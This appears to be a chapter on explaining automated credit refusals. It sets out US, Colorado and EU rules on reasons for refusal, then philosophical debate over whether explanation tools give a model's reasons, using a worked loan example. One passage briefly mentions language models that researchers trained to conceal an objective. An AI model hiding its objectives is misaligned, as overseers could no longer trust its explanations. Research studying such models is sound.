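US law required lenders to give reasons long before explanation tools existed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires lenders to give applicants a notice with specific reasons when they refuse credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* describes these notices as intended to make lending decisions transparent and help protect applicants from discrimination.

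The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, sets out the detailed rules in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. A lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons it gives must be the principal ones and must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. It may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand how that factor relates to creditworthiness.

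The commentary does not set a number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender also does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may list "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. The reader then has to guess whether it was too short or too long, as readers of unsigned scores had to guess the direction of an effect in the wine experiment.

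For scoring systems, the commentary allows various methods of choosing the reasons and describes two. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who reached or slightly exceeded the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

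For some refusals, the lender has less choice about which reasons to give. If a bankruptcy or another single factor triggers an automatic refusal, the lender has to name that factor. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB told lenders that they could not use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB added that lenders could not rely on the reasons in its sample checklist when those did not accurately describe the refusal.

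The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency said that the withdrawals were not necessarily final, but that it should not itself enforce or rely on the guidance. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the regulation itself and never depended on the circulars.

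The CFPB may have replaced the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), an industry column, reports that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026 with much the same message. Because the numbers and content are similar, the column may have confused the two, so the report needs confirmation from the CFPB.

Regulation B changed in 2026, but its rules on notices apparently did not. The US Government Accountability Office's review, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), lists amendments on three other subjects, including disparate impact, the principle that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. The new rule removed that principle from Regulation B effective 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation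 B*. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule in court.

An applicant whose notice names her university may discover that the lender penalises graduates of women's colleges, making university a proxy for sex. Under the amended regulation, she would find it harder to bring a claim based on that discovery unless she could show that the lender intended to discriminate.

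Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027, when its amended AI law takes effect. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them, and let them correct errors. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has since adopted rules that extend its definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection. Showing all the data prevents a bank from hiding an input, but does not tell the applicant which inputs led to the refusal.

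### Information about automated decisions in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are made without human involvement and have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2022, scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and Bordt and colleagues, who reviewed the law that year, expected that the Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

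In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough.

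The Court added that it might be enough to tell a person the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. This describes a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not specify which data to vary, how many alternatives to give, or what comparison group to use.

The judgment also requires a company that considers the information a trade secret to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An official who examines the information at that stage could check the company's account against the procedure it used, which the person could not do alone.

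Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions in which a human took part. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

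Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. However, in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems of this kind, including their classification, to as late as 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on that classification, so anyone who wants to use the right against a lender has to check the Act's amended timetable as well as the article's own date.

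| Rule | Method | Number of reasons | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Not fixed; two examples given | Not fixed; more than four unlikely to help | Either of two, or a method with similar results |
| GDPR, as read in C-203/22 | Not fixed; the effect of different data may be enough | Not fixed | Not specified |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not fixed | Not fixed; "main elements" | Not specified |

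### One refusal with two lawful lists

The earlier loan model shows how much freedom these rules leave. It gives two points for each unit of income and one for each unit of savings, and the lender requires nine points. The refused applicant gets six points for income and one for savings. Suppose that applicants who only just pass average eight points for income and 1.5 for savings. The two methods in the US commentary then give different results:

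| Comparison group | Shortfall in income points | Shortfall in savings points | Reasons on the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0 | 4 | Savings |
| Applicants who just passed | 2 | 0.5 | Income, savings |

Both lists come from methods that the commentary expressly accepts. The ban on leaving out a principal reason does not determine which list the lender must use, because income is a principal reason under one method and not a reason at all under the other. For a weighted sum like this one, the shortfalls are SHAP scores with the sign reversed, and the comparison group is the background data. In a more complex model, a factor may have no separate score, and the lender then has to argue that its tool's results are similar enough to those of one of the two methods.

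The rule is stricter about gender. If a lender's model scored gender, and gender was a principal reason under the method the lender used, omitting it would violate Regulation B, however the lender preferred to rank explanations. Bob could not defend his letter to Alice by saying he ranks them by distance.

In the EU, the lender could probably satisfy the Court's test by telling the applicant that one more unit of income or two more units of savings would have led to approval. The first list is harder to defend under that test. An applicant who read a notice that mentions only savings would not learn that income counts, let alone that it counts double, so the notice would hardly explain the principles the lender applied. Article 86 gives even less guidance, since either list could pass as the main elements of the decision.

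In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan discuss the discretion that such rules leave. They point out that US notices and counterfactual explanations both highlight some features and withhold others. Whoever chooses the features has to assume that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, that statistics about other applicants show how hard it would be, that the change would affect nothing else in the person's life, and that the model will stay the same.

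In the loan example, an applicant with a secure job and low rent might find it easiest to save two more units, while another might find it easier to work extra hours. The lender cannot tell from two numbers which applicant it is dealing with. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox, because a lender trying to respect applicants' priorities would have to ask intrusive questions about their lives and then decide for them which advice to give.

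They also warn that this discretion gives decision makers unchecked power. A bank that sells savings accounts might prefer the list that mentions only savings. Disclosing more options would weaken that power, but it would also reveal more of the model, which lenders want to protect from competitors and from applicants who might game it. With only two features, it would reveal little more. The lender could print both lists and name the comparison group for each, and the notice would still contain fewer than four reasons.

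## Whether the reasons shown are the model's own

Both lists on such a notice would describe the lender's formula accurately, but philosophers disagree about whether a model can have reasons. When a loan officer refuses an application, people can ask what the officer thought counted against it. The answer is a reason explanation, which explains an action by the considerations that the agent thought favoured it. Readers can draw the same conclusions from an explanation tool's output if it is also a reason explanation, but otherwise some of those conclusions will be false.

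The positions are easier to compare if the earlier loan model also uses postcode. The lender keeps its formula of 2 × income + savings and its pass mark of nine, but now deducts three points from applicants who live in one particular postcode. An applicant from there with income 4 and savings 2 scores 8 + 2 − 3 = 7, so the lender refuses the loan. The same applicant would score 10 and pass if they lived in any other postcode. An explanation tool correctly reports that the postcode lowered the applicant's score by three points.

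### Treating a model like an official

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that explanation tools can account for a model's decisions much as people account for their own. The argument has four premises:

1. A model that does an official's job should, as a rule, meet the same standards of explanation as the official.
2. People normally judge an official decision from a short account of the beliefs and aims behind it. When a council bans tall buildings, they want to know the two or three considerations that weighed with the majority, not the state of each councillor's brain.
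3. Such an account is enough because it is short enough to understand and accurate enough to predict what the decision maker would do in other cases.
4. An explanation of a model can have both of these properties.

Zerilli concludes that a short explanation is often enough to judge whether a model's decision is justified, even if it leaves out or idealises most of the computation.

The fourth premise draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which is treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and aims in order to predict what it will do. People do this with chess computers because it is far easier than working through the program. Zerilli does not claim that models literally have beliefs, only that something in them plays the same part in predicting their behaviour. In the loan example, the explanation would be that the model "believes" people from this postcode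 are likely to default and "aims" to identify likely defaulters. Someone who accepts this explanation will correctly predict that the same applicant would succeed at another address. The applicant also learns enough to object that an address is a poor ground for refusing credit.

*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* allows that a short explanation is sometimes not enough. A medical model may associate asthma with recovery from pneumonia because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. A reviewer who knows only that asthma counted in a patient's favour cannot judge the recommendation. The postcode raises the same problem if nobody knows why borrowers there default.

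On this view an explanation is wrong if it predicts badly, but a false explanation can also predict well. Suppose an explanation attributes the three-point deduction to the applicant's ethnic group, which the model does not use. Of 100 applicants from the postcode, 90 belong to the group, and of 100 applicants from elsewhere, 10 do. The explanation correctly predicts whether an applicant loses the points in 180 of the 200 cases. It is wrong only for the 10 applicants from the postcode who are outside the group and the 10 group members from elsewhere. Zerilli discusses a similar explanation, which cites race when a model uses only criminal history and age, and calls it misleading to some degree but still valuable if it predicts accurately. It may be valuable as a warning about unequal outcomes, but an applicant who relied on it would be mistaken about what the model does.

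The required accuracy is also vague. Zerilli asks that explanations predict a model's decisions at least as well as the reasons people give predict their own decisions, but accepts that it may be impossible to measure how well people's reasons do this.

The comparison with officials has weaknesses too. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects the claim that human and AI decisions are equally opaque, because people can use the reasons they give to regulate their later conduct. A loan officer who says that only income matters has some incentive to judge the next applicant on income alone, whereas a tool's report leaves the model unchanged. Zerilli also assumes that models are too simple to have hidden motives. That is reasonable for a credit-scoring model, but not for the language models described earlier that researchers trained to conceal an objective. The assumption also leaves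 out the lender, which may have its own motives for choosing an explanation.

### Reasons for the person who decides

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) starts from the question of who is responsible when someone acts on a model's recommendation. Its example is a hiring manager, but the argument applies equally to a loan officer.

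They first argue that someone should be accountable for a harmful decision, and that this often has to be the person who makes it with the model's help. That person is responsible only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. An officer who follows the loan model without knowing about the postcode knows that they are refusing an applicant, but may have no way to know that they are discriminating. If an officer disagrees with the model, the model may have detected a pattern the officer missed, or it may be wrong. If the officer's own reasons are inconclusive and the model's are unavailable, either choice is arbitrary. The officer therefore needs the model's reasons to compare with their own.

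Baum and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reason. A normative reason is a fact that favours an action, while a motivating reason is whatever the agent relied on, true or not. Someone who eats spinach because they think it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason, even though the belief is false. For a model, Baum and colleagues count information as a motivating reason if it plays a certain role in determining the output, and they do not require the model to be aware of it. The postcode is a motivating reason in this sense, but the officer still has to judge whether it is a good reason to refuse credit. *Artificial intelligence explainability* adds that these tools may show which features carry weight but do not supply good reasons that justify an outcome to the people affected.

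Baum and colleagues also want explanations to include the role each piece of information played. They imagine a job candidate whose mother bribed Yale to admit her. The bribe might count against the candidate, or it might only cancel the credit she would otherwise get for her degree. The counterfactual explanation that the model would have recommended her without the bribe fits both cases. The postcode can create the same ambiguity. One lender might deduct three points for it, while another might deduct nothing but ignore the savings of anyone who lives there.

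| The applicant's score | Lender that deducts points | Lender that ignores savings |
|---|---|---|
| At the current address | 7, refused | 8, refused |
| At another address | 10, approved | 10, approved |
| At the current address with two more units of savings | 9, approved | 8, refused |

Both lenders could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a different postcode would have led to approval. But if the applicant then saved more, only one of the lenders would approve them.

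On this account, an explanation must name information that actually contributed to the output, not just information that predicts it. Citing the applicant's ethnic group is therefore false even though it predicts the output well. This standard is harder to apply to complex models, for which Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations for similar inputs, then reading the reasons from that. They cite LIME as a useful starting point, though not as a source of reason explanations by itself. However, the simpler system can use different information from the original even if the two agree on every case tested, as in the earlier example of a feature and its exact copy.

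### Graff's objection

Graff (2025) rejects both positions in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. Graff divides theories of reason explanation into two families and argues that neither applies to these tools.

According to causal and dispositional theories, motivating reasons depend on the agent's causal states or dispositions. But the agent must also regard the consideration as counting in favour of the action, and Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's states could provide that attitude. For example, if a software bug deducted three points from every tenth application, an applicant's place in the queue would help determine the output. The functional definition seems to make that place one of the model's reasons, although nothing in the system treats it as a sign of risk.

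According to interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision maker's perspective. Whoever gives one must therefore be able to answer further questions about why the decision maker thought something mattered. A loan officer who is asked why the postcode counts against an applicant might say that a local factory has closed and its workers may struggle to repay. The equivalent answer for the model is that past borrowers from the postcode defaulted more often, so training produced a deduction. This explains where the deduction came from but does not describe a concern of the model's. Graff argues that black-box models lack the recognisable concerns and beliefs that this kind of explanation requires.

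The difference affects what a reader can predict. The officer with the factory in mind would probably make an exception for an applicant who works in another town, and would worry about factory workers in the next postcode. The loan model deducts three points from the commuter and none from the factory workers in the next postcode. A reader who took the postcode to be the model's reason in the full sense could wrongly expect it to spare the commuter and deduct points from those workers.

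Graff warns of such false expectations, and of possible over-reliance. People do seem inclined to think of machines in terms of purposes. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), participants rated explanations that gave a self-driving car's purpose above counterfactual ones. But this does not show that the word "reason" makes people rely on a model too much. To test that directly, researchers could show two groups the same scores, labeled "reasons" for one group and "factors in the calculation" for the other, and compare how often each group followed bad advice.

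The dispute is partly about words, because Zerilli and Baum et al. claim only that something in a model plays the role of a belief or a reason. Both sides could accept that the postcode lowered the score by three points. Graff's preference for causal explanations seems safer for a notice to an applicant, because that statement gives the useful information without suggesting that a concern lay behind the score. A causal explanation can also keep the best part of the other view by specifying whether the postcode lowers the score directly or cancels the credit for savings.

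Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, also objects to causal language, because models are mathematical objects. A formula doesn't cause anything, although a computer running it does. The objection makes little difference to how someone would check the loan explanation. They would change only the postcode and see whether the score rises by three points. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong.

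In a later doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff argues more broadly that AI systems do not have moral reasons because they do not share the human "form of life", a term from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff* describes this as belonging to a moral community whose members learn from one another and hold one another responsible. If this is correct, making an explanation tool more accurate would not supply the missing reasons. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, similarly argues that the moral case for a right to explanation requires something difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. An applicant who wants to know why it was right to count the postcode should therefore ask the lender, which chose to use the model.

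### Explanation tools as instruments

Philosophers of technology use the term "technological mediation" for the idea that an instrument helps to form what people perceive through it and does not merely transmit information. A thermal camera, for example, turns the heat radiating from a house into an image, so its user sees warm and cold patches that are otherwise invisible. The user also chooses the colour scale, and a wall that looks like a serious heat leak when red begins at 15°C may hardly stand out when red begins at 25°C. The image directs attention to surface temperature and away from anything the camera does not record, such as damp or noise.

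Similarly, a SHAP chart shows a refusal as a set of bars, and the applicant comes to see the decision as separate forces of different sizes. The background data affect the length of the bars, much as the colour scale affects the image.

Benjamin, Kinkeldey and colleagues (2021) applied this idea in *Explanation Strategies as an Empirical-Analytical Lens for Socio-Technical Contextualization* after a difficulty in their own project. They were developing software for a natural history institution whose departments rarely cooperated. It used machine learning to group research projects by theme, so that staff could find colleagues with related interests. When staff saw the first prototype, they tended to interpret it in ways that reinforced existing ideas about the institution. They also took the picture to show things "as they really are", although the researchers had meant it as a proposal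 about where people might cooperate.

To analyse such readings, Benjamin and colleagues distinguished the explanation method (the algorithm), the explanation (its output, such as a chart), and the explanation strategy (how a person in a particular setting reasons about what the output means). They took the last concept from the philosopher Christoph Hubig, who argues that the outputs of technology have no inherent meaning, so people infer the most plausible one from their background and circumstances. For example, someone who already thinks two departments are unrelated may read a gap between their projects on the screen as confirmation, when the gap could result from how the software measures similarity.

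The researchers then held a design workshop with experts in the institution's subjects but not in machine learning. The participants worked with possible explanations of the system, and the researchers analysed their interpretations in terms of explanation strategies. Benjamin and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. It can show that explanation strategies help to describe how people read explanations in a real workplace, but not how common a reading is or that a different display would have prevented it. Online experiments with recruited participants leave out this workplace setting.

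Some mediated images are more accurate than others. Polished metal gives off little heat radiation, so a hot metal pipe can look cool to a thermal camera, but a thermometer pressed against the pipe will reveal the error. An explanation of the loan decision can also be checked, by changing the postcode and seeing whether the output changes. The theory of mediation does not provide this check, but it may help explain why many readers in the earlier experiments drew wrong conclusions from correct charts.

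In medicine, *Rethinking explainability* (2022) uses a related approach called postphenomenology, which examines how technologies shape people's relations with the world and one another. It criticises both those who say medical AI must be explainable and those who dismiss the issue. It argues that explainability concerns physicians more than patients, and that a lack of it creates no new problem when the two meet. Patients already depend on scans and laboratory tests that few of them could explain. They mainly need a physician who can judge what a result means for their care.

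This is a good argument against making explainability the only condition for using medical AI. Physicians still have to decide when to disregard a recommendation, though evidence of how often the model is right for similar patients may help them more than a list of features. The argument applies less well to lending, where applicants usually have no professional on their side to interpret the result. If a hospital does show an explanation, its accuracy still matters because a physician may act on it.

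### Which question the explanation answers

An applicant may want to know why a colleague with the same income and savings got a loan, and the postcode answers that. A developer may want to know why training produced the deduction for that postcode, and citing the postcode only restates the question. An older theory in philosophy of science held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. By that standard, the formula and the applicant's details would fully explain the refusal, whoever was asking, since anyone can calculate a score of 7 from them.

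Pragmatic theories therefore treat an explanation as an answer to a particular why-question. *Explanation for Whom?*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, gives the example of a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything. The usual measures, such as faithfulness and stability, describe how the plot relates to the model but reveal little about how well it answers someone's question. The paper proposes records that give a labelled answer to each of several legitimate questions about one decision and keep the differences between the answers visible. The refusal notice described earlier, with its two lists of reasons, would be a small step toward such records.

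*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* applies the pragmatic theory to credit models. It points out that some tools can generate only certain types of explanation, so choosing a tool for a complex model also means deciding which types to prefer.

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, sorts explanations into four types and judges each by whether it identifies something people can change to get the effect they want. The table shows how these types apply to the postcode model.

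| Type | Question | Answer | Evidence against the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic: exposes the mechanism | What in the model lowered the score? | A deduction for the postcode | The score stays at 7 without the deduction |
| Explication: makes an output understandable | Why did this applicant score 7 when a colleague with the same income and savings scored 10? | They live in different postcodes | The applicant still scores 7 with the colleague's postcode |
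| Expectation: supports general predictions | How will the model treat other people from the postcode? | It will deduct three points from each | Some of them lose no points |
| Role: justifies the use of the model | Why does the lender use this score? | It predicts who will default | Borrowers with low scores repay as often as others |

Even when explanations differ only because they answer different questions, each can still answer its own question incorrectly. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues that researchers should first specify an explanation method's purpose so that they can evaluate the method objectively.

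Other pragmatic accounts make error harder to define. Yao notes that people can judge separately whether an explanation is true and whether it helps someone understand. Students learn Newtonian physics first because it is easier to understand, although it is only approximately true. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, makes understanding the main goal and relaxes the demand for truth. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* points out that simplified scientific models can provide genuine understanding even though they misrepresent their subjects.

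A simplified explanation can be harmless if people are told where it applies. If a neural network's deduction for the postcode varies between 2.8 and 3.2 points, "about three points" is accurate enough for almost every applicant. An explanation that attributes the deduction to the applicant's ethnic group is wrong in a different way, because it names the wrong feature. Someone who judged explanations only by the feeling of understanding could not distinguish the two, because an applicant might find both equally clear.

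Under the why-question account, a lender whose explanation is shown to be wrong can also make the excuse that it was answering another question. For instance, the lender might tell the refused applicant only that their savings were too low. That correctly answers what could bring approval, since two more units would be enough, but it is the wrong answer to why the colleague with the same savings got the loan. The lender can use this excuse only if it did not have to state the question along with its answer.
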